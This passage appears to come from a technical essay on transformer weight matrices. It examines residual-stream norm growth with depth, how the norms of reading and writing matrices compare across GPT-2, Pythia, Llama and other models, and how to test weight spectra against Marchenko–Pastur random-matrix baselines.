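The norm of the residual stream also grows with depth. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks and a stream of width 1600, it grows by about 4.5% per block between blocks 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$. These figures exclude the first token, whose norm grows far more steeply in the early blocks. The norms of the attention and MLP outputs grow at about this rate too, although the attention outputs fall behind from around block 30.

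This growth is surprising because every layer reads a normalised copy of the stream. If all layers had weights of the same scale and responded to their inputs in the same way, each would write an update of about the same length $a$. After $n$ updates, the stream would have length $a\sqrt{n}$ if the updates were perpendicular to one another, and $an$, the maximum, if they all pointed the same way. Neither length grows exponentially with $n$, so later layers must write longer updates.

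One layer may produce longer outputs than another because its weights turn an input of the same length into a longer output, or because its inputs are different. Two inputs of equal length can produce outputs of very different lengths if one activates many neurons and the other activates few.

Random inputs help to separate these possibilities. If the entries of $x$ are independent, with mean zero and variance one, then for any matrix $M$

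$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Mx\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(M^\top M) = \|M\|_F^2 .$$

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the root-mean-square length of its output on random inputs of standard size. In GPT-2 XL, the norms of the 25 OV products in each block, with gains folded in, rise with depth at about the same rate as the norms of the attention outputs. Much of this growth therefore comes from the weights. However, the summed output of all 25 heads on a random vector is about five times as long as a real attention output. Possible reasons are that real residual streams differ from random vectors and that heads may attend heavily to the first token, whose value vectors may be small.

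Conjecture's curves show that the norm of $W_O$ rises only weakly with depth in this model. The rest of the growth in the OV products must come from $W_V$, from the gains folded into it, or from closer alignment between $W_V$ and $W_O$. The evidence therefore doesn't support describing the growth in the OV products as growth of the writing matrices.

The growth in MLP output norms is harder to explain. On random inputs, the norms grow at the observed rate from block 30 to block 43, so here too the weights cause at least part of the growth. But the norms of $W_{\text{in}}$, $W_{\text{out}}$ and the bias vectors do not grow at that rate. The share of active neurons (those with a positive input to GELU) does rise roughly exponentially between block 5 and about block 20.

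A short calculation shows how this can happen without any increase in norm. Let $w_j$ be neuron $j$'s row of the folded $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b_j$ its folded bias. For an input with independent standard normal entries, the neuron receives a normal variable with mean $b_j$ and standard deviation $\|w_j\|$, so

$$P(\text{neuron } j \text{ is active}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b_j}{\|w_j\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A bias of $-1.5\,\|w_j\|$ makes the neuron active on 6.7% of inputs, and a bias of $-\|w_j\|$ on 15.9%. The neuron is active more than twice as often, although its weight norm has not changed and its bias has become smaller in absolute value. For an MLP with biases, it is therefore worth plotting the distribution of $b_j/\|w_j\|$ by block alongside the norms.

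Random inputs again exaggerate the level, since they activate about four times as many GPT-2 XL neurons as real inputs do.

How much an update lengthens the stream also depends on its direction. A block's combined update must be at least 4.5% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, and that minimum is enough only if the update points exactly along the stream. A perpendicular update would have to be $\sqrt{1.045^2 - 1} \approx 30\%$ as long as the stream. The actual updates in GPT-2 XL are much shorter than that, so they must point partly along the stream.

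### Eleven GPT-2-style checkpoints

Garbers and Oh extended the comparison in 2026 to eleven checkpoints with the GPT-2 architecture. Two are the English GPT-2 small and medium, which Conjecture had already measured. The others are two Russian models, one model each for Vietnamese, Chinese, Portuguese, Japanese and Turkish, one that generates poems and one that generates stories. The norms of $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ rise almost linearly with depth. The norms of $W_{\text{in}}$ and of the fused query-key-value matrix show related but weaker trends that vary more between models.

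This is good evidence that the rise in writing norms does not depend on English text or on one tokenizer. It is weaker evidence about the size of the rise. Garbers and Oh found the shared shape clearer after converting each model's values to z-scores, which means subtracting the model's mean over layers and dividing by the standard deviation. A slight rise and a steep one can have the same z-scores. For example, norms of 10, 11 and 12 in three blocks become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do norms of 10, 30 and 50. Garbers and Oh call their interpretation qualitative.

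Fusing the query, key and value matrices can also hide opposite trends, because the fused matrix's squared norm is the sum of the three squared norms. Suppose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ each fall from 100 to 80 between an early and a late block while $W_V$ rises from 60 to 104. The fused norm is 154 in both blocks. GPT-2 small's nearly constant fused norm is therefore compatible with its falling QK product and rising OV product.

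Garbers and Oh suggest that the fused norm stays nearly constant because the softmax normalises the attention scores, but this explanation is doubtful because the softmax's output depends on the scale of the scores. Only adding the same constant to every score leaves the output unchanged. If doubling $W_Q$ changes a head's scores from 1 and 0 to 2 and 0, its attention weights change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12, so the head attends more sharply.

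The "almost linear" rise in these checkpoints is compatible with the exponential growth in GPT-2 XL. Over 12 blocks, a linear and an exponential rise from 1 to 1.7 differ by less than 4% at the midpoint, which is too little to see in noisy norms. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the stream grows 4.9-fold over 36 blocks, so at the midpoint it would be 2.95 times its starting value if growth were linear and 2.2 times if it were exponential.

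### Why later layers might write more

One proposed reason is that normalisation makes old content hard to delete but easy to outweigh. Suppose an earlier layer has written a vector of length 10 into a stream of length 50 for one token, and a vector of length 20 in the same direction into a stream of length 100 for another. After normalisation, the two vectors have the same length. A later layer would have to write −10 to delete the first and −20 to delete the second, but based on this component alone it can only write the same amount for both. If it writes −15, it overshoots by 5 for the first token and leaves 5 for the second.

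A layer can outweigh old content without information about the stream's norm. If the norm grows by 4.5% per block, content that no layer renews shrinks to about a fifth of its original share of the normalised stream after 36 blocks.

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*. If $L$ layers each write an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is $L$. The next layer must therefore write a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite the stream.

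If each layer's update is perpendicular to the stream and its length is a fixed fraction $r$ of the stream's length, each update multiplies the stream's length by $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$, so the length grows exponentially with depth. With updates of constant length, a layer's relative influence would instead decline with depth. GPT-2 XL makes 96 updates, and the last would be about a tenth as long as the stream it was added to.

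Franke and colleagues also trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and found that deeper layers received residual stream vectors with larger norms. They think the larger layer outputs probably come from the gains of the normalisation layers, because regularisation limits the size of the weights. If so, much of the growth would be missing from the raw weight norms but would appear in the norms of the OV products with the gains folded in.

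Some models from the research group EleutherAI seem to be counterexamples to the deletion argument. Their streams get shorter over part of the network, which should not happen if layers can only add new content on top of the old. The usual reply is that a layer can delete content if the normalisation scale is predictable. For example, if every token's stream has length 75 at some block, fixed weights can write a vector of the right length to cancel old content.

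The residual stream at the first token of a text is consistent with this reply. That token can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same special token, its residual stream is the same in every text. The norm of that stream rises steeply with depth and later falls.

But this reply weakens the original explanation. If ordinary tokens also have predictable stream lengths, their layers could delete old content and wouldn't need to outweigh it. One could check this by measuring how much stream length varies between tokens at each block, since streams should shrink only where that variation is small. The alignment of updates in GPT-2 XL also weakens the explanation, because an update that points along the existing stream reinforces old content. Some layers may be renewing information that later layers still need, but nobody has established this. The deletion argument offers a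 plausible but unproven reason for growth.

### Variance growth in newer models

Work on newer pre-norm models mostly measures the variance of the stream's entries, which is the squared length divided by the width if the mean is zero. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports this variance for a 12-block Llama-style model with 130 million parameters. The variance stayed fairly stable in the early blocks. In the deeper blocks, it grew substantially after 2,000 training steps and reached about 175 in the last block within 10,000 steps. A variant with smaller initial weights showed similar growth.

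Sun and colleagues call the growth exponential, but their lemma gives exponential growth only as an upper bound and linear growth as a lower one. Writing $\sigma_\ell^2$ for the variance at block $\ell$, and assuming normally distributed, independent streams and weights, they derive

$$\sigma_\ell^2 = \sigma_1^2\, \Theta\!\left( \prod_{k=1}^{\ell-1} \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\Big) \right),$$

where $\Theta$ allows for constant factors. Without those factors, each block adds $\sigma_k$ to the variance. The standard deviation then grows by about one half per block and the variance by roughly $\ell^2/4$, which is quadratic. Updates of constant length that point partly along the stream would give the same kind of growth. A growing stream is therefore not enough to show that the writing norms grow.

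Sun and colleagues argue that this growth makes deep layers ineffective. They removed single blocks from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Removing a block after the 18th usually lowered the score only slightly. In LLaMA2-13B, the angle between the streams of different blocks approaches zero over the last third of the network.

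This fits poorly with the idea that later layers write more to maintain their influence. At least in these models, late updates either grow more slowly than the stream or mostly lengthen it without changing its direction. Normalisation removes changes in length, so an update in exactly the stream's direction only reduces the effect of later updates.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of block $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. In the 130-million-parameter model, it held the variance to about 25 and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.73 to 25.76. Later results support the variance growth better than they support the remedy:

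- *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that, at fixed width, the variance in the last layer increases with the number of layers.
- *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied LayerNorm Scaling to models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Three diagnostics showed no better use of the later layers.
- *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested networks of up to 512 layers. Ordinary pre-norm networks stopped improving after 256 layers, but those with LayerNorm Scaling already got worse beyond 96.

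### Models in which the reading norms rise

Outside the GPT-2 family, reading norms can rise with depth. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) covers EleutherAI's Pythia models from 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Across these sizes, the fused query-key-value norms reliably grow far larger in the last blocks than in earlier ones. The gains tend to fall in the first block and rise in later ones, roughly in order of depth, so folding them in would probably make the rise steeper.

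Part of the rise may come from the uneven split between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that Kim found in the deep layers of Pythia 410M, where the norms differ by a factor of up to about 6. Take two matrices with equal norms and rescale them until one norm is six times the other, without changing the QK product. Their combined norm grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{6 + 1/6}{2}} \approx 1.76,$$

so a 76% rise can occur with no change in the function. Pythia 1B lacks this imbalance, which makes it a better model for checking whether the QK product itself grows with depth.

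Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) report a similar rise in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*. They trained a 12-block model with the architecture of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on 100 million words. Up to step 4,000, the attention matrices had nearly identical norms in all blocks. After that, the norms grew more in the later blocks, most of all in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The ratio of the norms of these two matrices stayed within 5% of one in every block, so an uneven split between them cannot explain the rise.

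However, Manna and colleagues trained their model for only 30,800 steps, which is less than the listed learning-rate warm-up of 32,000 steps, so the learning rate was still rising when the run ended. They also used a single random seed. Their result shows that query and key norms can rise with depth without becoming unbalanced, but not that they usually do so in fully trained models.

These counterexamples concern attention. Manna and colleagues did not track the MLP matrices, and Conjecture described how the MLP norms in Pythia change during training but did not report a comparable rise towards the last blocks. The norm of $W_{\text{in}}$ may still stay fairly level with depth in models where the norms of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ do not, so each reading matrix should be plotted as a separate curve.

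Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, plotted the norms of weight matrices in Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. For each type of matrix, whether reading or writing, the norm stayed largely unchanged across layers. The norms of the fused query-key-value matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ were generally of the same order, but those of $W_O$ differed markedly.

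Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori have no explanation for either observation. They had proved that, in certain networks, training to a stationary point with weight decay gives every layer the same Frobenius norm, but the proof does not cover residual connections or normalisation layers. Since they plotted raw norms without fitting slopes, they could have missed a moderate trend or a trend in the gains. Still, not every model seems to show a rise as strong as the one in GPT-2 small and medium.

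| Models | Source | Writing norms with depth | Reading norms with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | Conjecture | rise | level, or fall early |
| GPT-2 large and XL | Conjecture | rise much less | level, or fall early |
| Eleven GPT-2-style checkpoints | Garbers and Oh | rise almost linearly | weaker trends, with Q, K and V fused |
| Pythia, 19M to 1.3B | Conjecture | no clear trend reported | fused Q, K and V much higher in the last blocks |
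| OPT-type model, 125M | Manna and colleagues | $W_O$ rises less than Q and K | Q and K rise most |
| Phi-2 and GPT-J | Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori | largely level | largely level |

### Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma

No published study appears to compare the norm of each matrix by depth across the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. Of the closest studies, *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) examines each type of matrix in LLaMA 3.2-1B, Qwen2 and SmolLM2, but combines the matrices from all layers before plotting their entries, so it doesn't show changes with depth. *Pre-PEFT Probing* (2026) gives query, key and value norms for each layer, but only in the vision encoders of InternVL2-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It also rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 within a model, which hides the size of the changes.

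The GPT-2 profile may not hold for these families, because they place normalisation differently. According to *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025), Llama 3 normalises before each layer, Gemma 2 before and after it, and OLMo 2 only after it. For Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, the gains of the output normalisation are therefore the quantity to plot, instead of the writing norms.

How the norms vary with depth at initialisation can differ as well. GPT-2's residual scaling shrinks the writing matrices equally in every block, so their norms start out equal across blocks. Sun and colleagues describe an initialisation in OLMo that divides the output projections of block $\ell$ by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{\ell}$. The writing matrices in block 16 then start with a quarter of the norm of those in block 1. If the norms were equal across blocks after training, those in later blocks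 would have grown more.

For a pre-norm model such as Llama 3, one can obtain the missing profile from a checkpoint and a few hundred ordinary tokens. The first step is to apply the checklist for comparing norms to every block and plot the gate norms separately. The second is to measure the average length of the residual stream vector and of each layer's update to it, leaving out the first token.

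If $n_\ell$ grows roughly exponentially with depth, the slope $\beta$ of a straight line fitted to $\ln n_\ell$ gives a growth rate of $e^\beta - 1$ per block. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream's norm grows 4.5% per block, which corresponds to a slope of 0.044. If the OV norms and the attention output norms have similar slopes, the weights can account for the growth in the outputs. If only the output norms grow, the cause is probably the attention patterns or the directions of the inputs.

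## Measuring the spectrum against a random matrix

Reading and writing matrices can also differ in their spectra. Before training, a weight matrix's entries are independent random numbers, and the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts its spectrum from its shape and the standard deviation of its entries. If singular values lie outside the predicted range after training, the entries have become dependent or differ in scale.

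### The range for a given shape

For an $m \times n$ matrix whose entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the law places the singular values between a lower and an upper edge:

$$\nu_- = \sigma\,\big|\sqrt{m} - \sqrt{n}\big|, \qquad \nu_+ = \sigma\,\big(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n}\big).$$

With the common initial value $\sigma = 0.02$, the upper edge is $0.02 \times (32 + 32) = 1.28$ for a 1024 × 1024 matrix and $0.02 \times (64 + 32) = 1.92$ for a 4096 × 1024 matrix. The squared Frobenius norm is close to $mn\sigma^2$, so the stable rank is about $mn/(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2$. The effective rank can be computed from the full distribution of singular values.

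| Random matrix, $\sigma = 0.02$ | Lower edge | Upper edge | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 ($W_Q$ or $W_O$, all heads) | 0 | 1.28 | 256 | 824 |
| 3072 × 1024 (fused $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$) | 0.47 | 1.75 | 412 | 977 |
| 4096 × 1024 ($W_{\text{in}}$, or $W_{\text{out}}$ transposed) | 0.64 | 1.92 | 455 | 989 |

These matrices are all untrained, yet the stable rank of the largest is almost twice that of the square one. Someone comparing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_O$ could easily mistake this difference for an effect of training. Comparing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}$ is safe because their shapes are transposes of each other, and transposing a matrix does not change its singular values. Comparing $W_Q$ with $W_O$ is also safe in most models because they have the same shape, but a fused query-key-value matrix has no writing matrix of the same shape.

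### Fitting the law to a trained matrix

Training changes the scale of a matrix, so the edges should be computed from the trained matrix's own standard deviation, $\hat\sigma = \|W\|_F/\sqrt{mn}$, rather than the initial one. This formula assumes the entries have mean zero, which is nearly true of most weight matrices. The outliers are the singular values above $\nu_+$ or below $\nu_-$. In a random matrix with a thousand rows and columns, the largest singular value usually falls within about 1% of the upper edge, so a value that exceeds the edge by less than that is weak evidence that the matrix differs from a random one. Square matrices have a lower edge of zero, so they cannot have outliers below it.

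Large outliers raise $\hat\sigma$ and can hide smaller ones. The random 1024 × 1024 matrix has a squared norm of 419. Adding ten singular values of 5 would raise it to about 669 and move the fitted edge from 1.28 to 1.62. A singular value of 1.5 would then count as part of the random bulk. To avoid this, one can leave out the outliers, fit the variance again and repeat until the number of outliers stops changing.

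Gain folding causes the opposite error, and only in reading matrices. Suppose a random 1024 × 1024 matrix follows a normalisation layer whose gains are 0.5 for half the coordinates and 1.5 for the other half. The fitted upper edge of the folded matrix is 1.43, but its singular values reach about 1.66. The uneven gains produce these outliers, even though the weights are still independent. Stacking heads of unequal size has a similar effect, so it helps to repeat the test on single heads.

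Shuffling a matrix's entries provides a baseline that needs no formula. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a test that permutes all the entries, which destroys the correlations between them but keeps their values. If a large singular value remains after the shuffle, it comes from a few unusually large entries. For a matrix with folded gains, shuffling within each column is better because it preserves each column's scale. The singular values of several shuffled copies give the range expected without correlations.

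### Results for BERT, Pythia and Llama

Staats and colleagues fitted the law in this way to BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, the spectrum of $W_Q$ departed from the law more than that of $W_O$ did, on average over all blocks.

They also tested whether the singular vectors of the outliers correspond to anything in the data. For each matrix, they ran text through the model, collected the matrix's inputs and computed the eigenvectors $f_j$ of the inputs' covariance matrix. The leading eigenvectors are the directions along which the inputs vary most. The overlap of the right singular vector $v_k$ is its largest cosine with any eigenvector:

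$$O_k = \max_j \,(v_k \cdot f_j).$$

Chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.12 in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 4096. The outliers of BERT's $W_{\text{in}}$ in block 10 had overlaps above 0.5, while the overlap was much lower for singular values between the edges.

| Matrix in block 10 | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ | large outliers, high overlap | large outliers, high overlap |
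| $W_K$, $W_V$ | large outliers, high overlap | large and small outliers, high overlap |
| $W_O$ | no strong outliers or overlap | no strong outliers or overlap |
| $W_{\text{in}}$ | large and small outliers, raised overlap | small outliers, high overlap |
| $W_{\text{gate}}$ | none in this model | small outliers, high overlap |
| $W_{\text{out}}$ | large and small outliers, raised overlap | no small outliers, minimal overlap |

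The two writing matrices therefore differ from each other. In Pythia, $W_{\text{out}}$ resembles $W_{\text{in}}$ more than it resembles $W_O$. In Llama, $W_{\text{out}}$ shows much less structure than the MLP's reading matrices. Staats and colleagues suspect that the gated MLP makes some of $W_{\text{out}}$'s weights redundant, but they did not test this.

The result for $W_O$ also depends on the block and the training step. In block 15 of Pythia, the largest singular values of $W_O$ do overlap with the input directions. In block 10, every type of matrix, including $W_O$, had gained some overlap after 1,000 training steps. $W_O$ later lost this overlap, while $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ gained more.

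### What the overlap measures for a writing matrix

Because the overlap uses right singular vectors, it describes only a matrix's input side. For a reading matrix, a high overlap means that the matrix responds strongly to directions in which the residual stream varies. The input of $W_O$ is the concatenated output of the heads, and the input of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector of neuron activations. A low overlap for $W_O$ therefore describes how $W_O$ relates to the heads' output, and does not show that $W_O$ writes to random directions in the stream.

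One would test the writing side by comparing the left singular vectors of $W_O$ with the main directions of the residual stream. A comparison with reading matrices should use the same stream covariance for both groups, measured at the same depth.

A further problem on the input side of $W_O$ is that the split of each head's OV product between $W_V$ and $W_O$ is arbitrary. The split affects the spectrum of $W_O$, the covariance of the heads' outputs and the overlap between them, so a near-random $W_O$ may belong to a head whose structure is mostly in $W_V$. The spectrum of the OV product is better to test because it does not depend on the split. The spectrum of a product of two random matrices doesn't follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the baseline has to come from multiplying random matrices with the same shapes and scales as $W_O$ and $W_V$.

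### Removing groups of singular values

Staats and colleagues next removed parts of the spectrum of Pythia's weight matrices to see how much the model depended on them. They ordered each matrix's singular values by size, divided them into ten equal groups, and set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, such as every $W_Q$. They then measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books.

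Removing the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity substantially for every type of matrix. For $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, the next groups also mattered, but progressively less. For $W_O$, only a few singular values had a significant effect. For $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a group from the middle.

The smallest singular values matter in these matrices partly because of their shape. A random square matrix already has many singular values near zero, so shrinking one further changes little. The singular values of a 4096 × 1024 matrix all start at 0.64 or above, so training can make the matrix's output nearly independent of a direction in its input by shrinking the corresponding singular value. Removing small singular values can then remove whatever the model still does with those directions.

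In the final version of the paper, Staats and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a more direct comparison. They report that setting the singular values outside the law's range to zero raises perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk. They also found that the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential group after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest singular values from BERT before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions hardly changed accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply.

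### More evidence on $W_O$

Conjecture had already noticed the unusual spectrum of $W_O$ in its February 2023 study of the Pythia models. The entries of the fused query-key-value matrix changed from a normal distribution to one with heavier tails at about step 20,000 of 140,000, while the MLP entries changed within the first few thousand steps. The entries of $W_O$ stayed mostly normal, and its spectrum stayed close to that of a random matrix with normal entries throughout training. The query-key-value matrices of some blocks developed large outliers, but these blocks differed between model sizes.

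Conjecture offered two explanations for the near-random spectrum of $W_O$. Poor conditioning may have left the matrix insufficiently trained, or such a spectrum may be the best one for its task. Conjecture's observations do not favour either explanation. They suggest that the effect varies between model families, because Conjecture saw more signs of normally distributed weights in Pythia than in GPT-2.

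*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) counts outliers in the attention matrices of eleven models and finds nearly as many in $W_O$ as in $W_Q$. In LLaMA-2-7B, for example, the average $W_O$ has 1,393 outliers among its 4,096 singular values, and the average $W_Q$ has 1,519. This seems to contradict the finding that $W_O$ stays close to random.

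The counts depend heavily on the estimate of the variance. Dewage and colleagues estimate it by dividing the median squared singular value by $1 + \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. For a random square matrix, this gives about a third of the correct value. With the standard formula for the edge, 31% of such a matrix's singular values would be classed as outliers. The next table compares this baseline with Dewage and colleagues' averages per block.

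| Model | Random square matrix | $W_Q$ | $W_K$ | $W_V$ | $W_O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 241 | 275 | 276 | 268 | 261 |
| OPT-125M | 241 | 299 | 296 | 271 | 267 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,288 | 1,519 | 1,517 | 1,392 | 1,393 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1,288 | 1,535 | not square | not square | 1,490 |

Most of the reported outliers are thus what a random matrix would produce. The excess over the baseline is more informative. In LLaMA-2-7B, it is 231 outliers for $W_Q$ and 105 for $W_O$, which is consistent with the claim that $W_O$ is closer to random.

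The same correction changes another of the paper's conclusions. Dewage and colleagues report a steep drop in the outliers of $W_V$ in models with grouped-query attention and infer that its structure is spread over many singular values. In LLaMA-3-8B, $W_V$ is 1024 × 4096 and has an average of 219 outliers. By this method, a random matrix of that shape would have about 137, compared with 1,288 for a square one, so the narrower shape is enough to explain the drop.

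Dewage and colleagues also give the share of the squared norm that lies above their edge, for which the random baseline is about 72%. For $W_O$ it is 79% in LLaMA-2-7B and 86% in LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 88% and 90% for $W_Q$. $W_O$ is therefore closer to random than $W_Q$, but the average $W_O$ in LLaMA-3-8B still differs from a random matrix. Staats and colleagues found no strong outliers in the $W_O$ matrices they examined in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The two results are compatible because, if many singular values shrink, the median falls and a larger share of the norm lies above an edge based on the median, while few or no values may cross an edge based on the total variance.

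### Effective rank in GPT-2-style models

Garbers and Oh measured the effective rank of each matrix in their eleven GPT-2-style checkpoints and found that it falls in the last few blocks. It falls most steeply in the two writing matrices, $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, so fewer directions account for a large share of what these blocks write. It also falls, less steeply, in $W_{\text{in}}$ and the fused query-key-value matrix.

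This does not directly contradict the results for Pythia and Llama. Staats and colleagues showed the overlaps for blocks 5, 10 and 15, whereas the decline occurs at the end of the network. They also compared $W_O$ with a random matrix, while Garbers and Oh compared each matrix with its counterparts in other blocks. The effective rank of $W_O$ can fall the most and still be closer to its random value than the effective rank of $W_Q$ is to its own. Checking this would require dividing each effective rank by the value for a random matrix of the same shape. At the width of GPT-2 medium, that value is 824 for $W_O$ and 977 for the fused matrix.

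The two sources do agree that spectra become more structured with depth. In Pythia-410M, Staats and colleagues found many more large singular values in block 20 than in block 2. *Addendum*, a follow-up to Conjecture's post on training, had hypothesized the opposite, that later layers should have more normal weights because fewer layers follow them, and processing through many layers makes weights less normal.

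### How the three measures can disagree

Outlier counts, stable rank and effective rank respond to different changes in the spectrum. Three changes to the singular values of a random 1024 × 1024 matrix with $\sigma = 0.02$ illustrate this, with the edge fitted to the new variance each time.

| Matrix | Outliers | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 256 | 824 |
| Largest singular value raised to 10 | 1 | 5 | 799 |
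| Largest 100 raised to 2 | 100 | 173 | 745 |
| Smallest 512 set to zero | about 16 | 229 | 498 |

Stable rank singles out the matrix with one very large singular value, the outlier count singles out the matrix with 100 moderately large values, and effective rank singles out the matrix that has lost half its directions. The 16 singular values counted as outliers in the last row were also in the original matrix, but they were below its edge of 1.28. Setting the small values to zero reduced the variance, which lowered the edge to 1.21, just below those 16 values.

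Late $W_O$ matrices can therefore have a lower effective rank without strong outliers, since shrinking many small singular values would be enough to lower it. Plotting the sorted singular values of the trained matrix over those of a shuffled copy helps tell this case from one with strong outliers, because it shows whether the two spectra differ at the top, in the middle or at the bottom.

### Whether reading matrices form one class

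In the three models in the table above whose attention matrices are all square, the outlier counts separate the matrices that determine where a head attends ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) from those that determine what it moves ($W_V$ and $W_O$). They do not separate reading from writing matrices, because $W_V$, which reads, has almost the same count as $W_O$, which writes. The LLaMA-2-7B averages for these two matrices differ by a single outlier. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ also have nearly equal counts. However, Staats and colleagues found strong outliers in Pythia's $W_V$ alongside a near-random $W_O$, so this division is not universal.

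$W_Q$ and $W_K$ can themselves develop differently. Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, trained 36 small GPT-style models on Wikipedia text split into characters. The models had 4, 6 or 8 layers and a width of 256. Three initialization schemes made $W_Q$ and $W_K$ independent, identical or dependent on separate halves of the stream's coordinates. Gupta and colleagues measured the spread of the queries and keys with the participation ratio,

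$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the queries or keys. The ratio equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and $r$ if it is spread equally over $r$ directions.

Averaging over four random seeds gave 54 trajectories, one for each combination of layer, depth and initialization scheme. The participation ratio of the queries rose in 49 of them, and that of the keys fell in 50. The difference grew in all 54.

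These are spectra of activations, not of weights. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the normalised stream, the queries have covariance $W_Q C W_Q^\top$ and the keys $W_K C W_K^\top$. Both matrices receive the same inputs, so the growing difference must come from the matrices, though not necessarily from their singular values. Two matrices with the same singular values give different participation ratios if only one of them has its largest singular values along the main directions of $C$.

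The divergence also does not last through ordinary pretraining. Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement on six series of public checkpoints, and the difference grew over training only in Pythia-70M. In GPT-2 small, it rose sharply during the first few percent of training and then shrank. The 54 trajectories probably cover this early phase.

In 8-layer models, Gupta and colleagues reset the singular values of $W_K$ to their initial values every 100 steps. Average attention entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention over more tokens, rose from 2.19 to 2.29. When they instead shrank all but the 32 largest singular values, entropy fell to 2.08, and the average effective rank of the matrix of query-key scores fell from 9.7 to 6.0. Each effect had the same direction in all five seeds. The spectrum of $W_K$ therefore affects how sharply the model attends, which is a reason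 to report $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately.

### What a near-random spectrum shows about learning

Outliers are fairly good evidence of learning once shuffling has ruled out a few large entries and uneven scales as their cause. In Staats and colleagues' models, they coincide with the main directions of the data. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* provides some theory for them by analysing a simplified attention layer, trained on synthetic sequences, in which queries and keys share their weights. Its equations predict the full spectrum of the trained query-key map, including isolated outliers.

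The reverse inference, from a near-random spectrum to a lack of learning, is much weaker. Multiplying a matrix by a rotation on either side changes its singular vectors but none of its singular values. Training could therefore rotate a random matrix towards useful directions without changing its spectrum. Conjecture found that $W_O$ does move during training in Pythia. Its distance from its initial value rose rapidly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000 and then slowly declined, much as its norm did.

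A random bulk can also hide a learned component completely. Suppose training adds a component with a single singular value $\theta$, unrelated to the initial weights, to a random $n \times n$ matrix. By a standard result of random matrix theory, an outlier appears only if $\theta > \sigma\sqrt{n}$, and then lies at about

$$\theta + \frac{\sigma^2 n}{\theta}.$$

For $n = 1024$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the threshold is 0.64. A component of size 1.0 produces an outlier at 1.41, but one of size 0.6 produces none. For a unit input along its own direction, the smaller component still adds an output of length 0.6, almost as much as the 0.64 from the whole random matrix. If the initial checkpoint is available, one can subtract it to remove the initial random numbers and examine the spectrum of the weight difference.

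A model may still need a matrix whose spectrum is nearly random. Dewage and colleagues removed 7,013 singular values below their edge, in the supposedly random part of the spectrum, from the $W_V$ matrices of LLaMA-3-8B. This was about a fifth of the total, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 66% to 25%, the level of guessing. Removing 47,676 such values from the $W_O$ matrices, more than a third of the total, lowered the score only to 61%.

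An experiment by Staats and colleagues on a small image classifier gives one reason. They trained one network normally and another with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. The frozen network reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% for the normal one. They then removed singular values from those two layers in each network until 80% of their sum was gone. The normal network still reached 50%, while the frozen one fell to chance. The frozen network's later layers had learned to use the outputs of the random matrices, so they depended on small details of those outputs.

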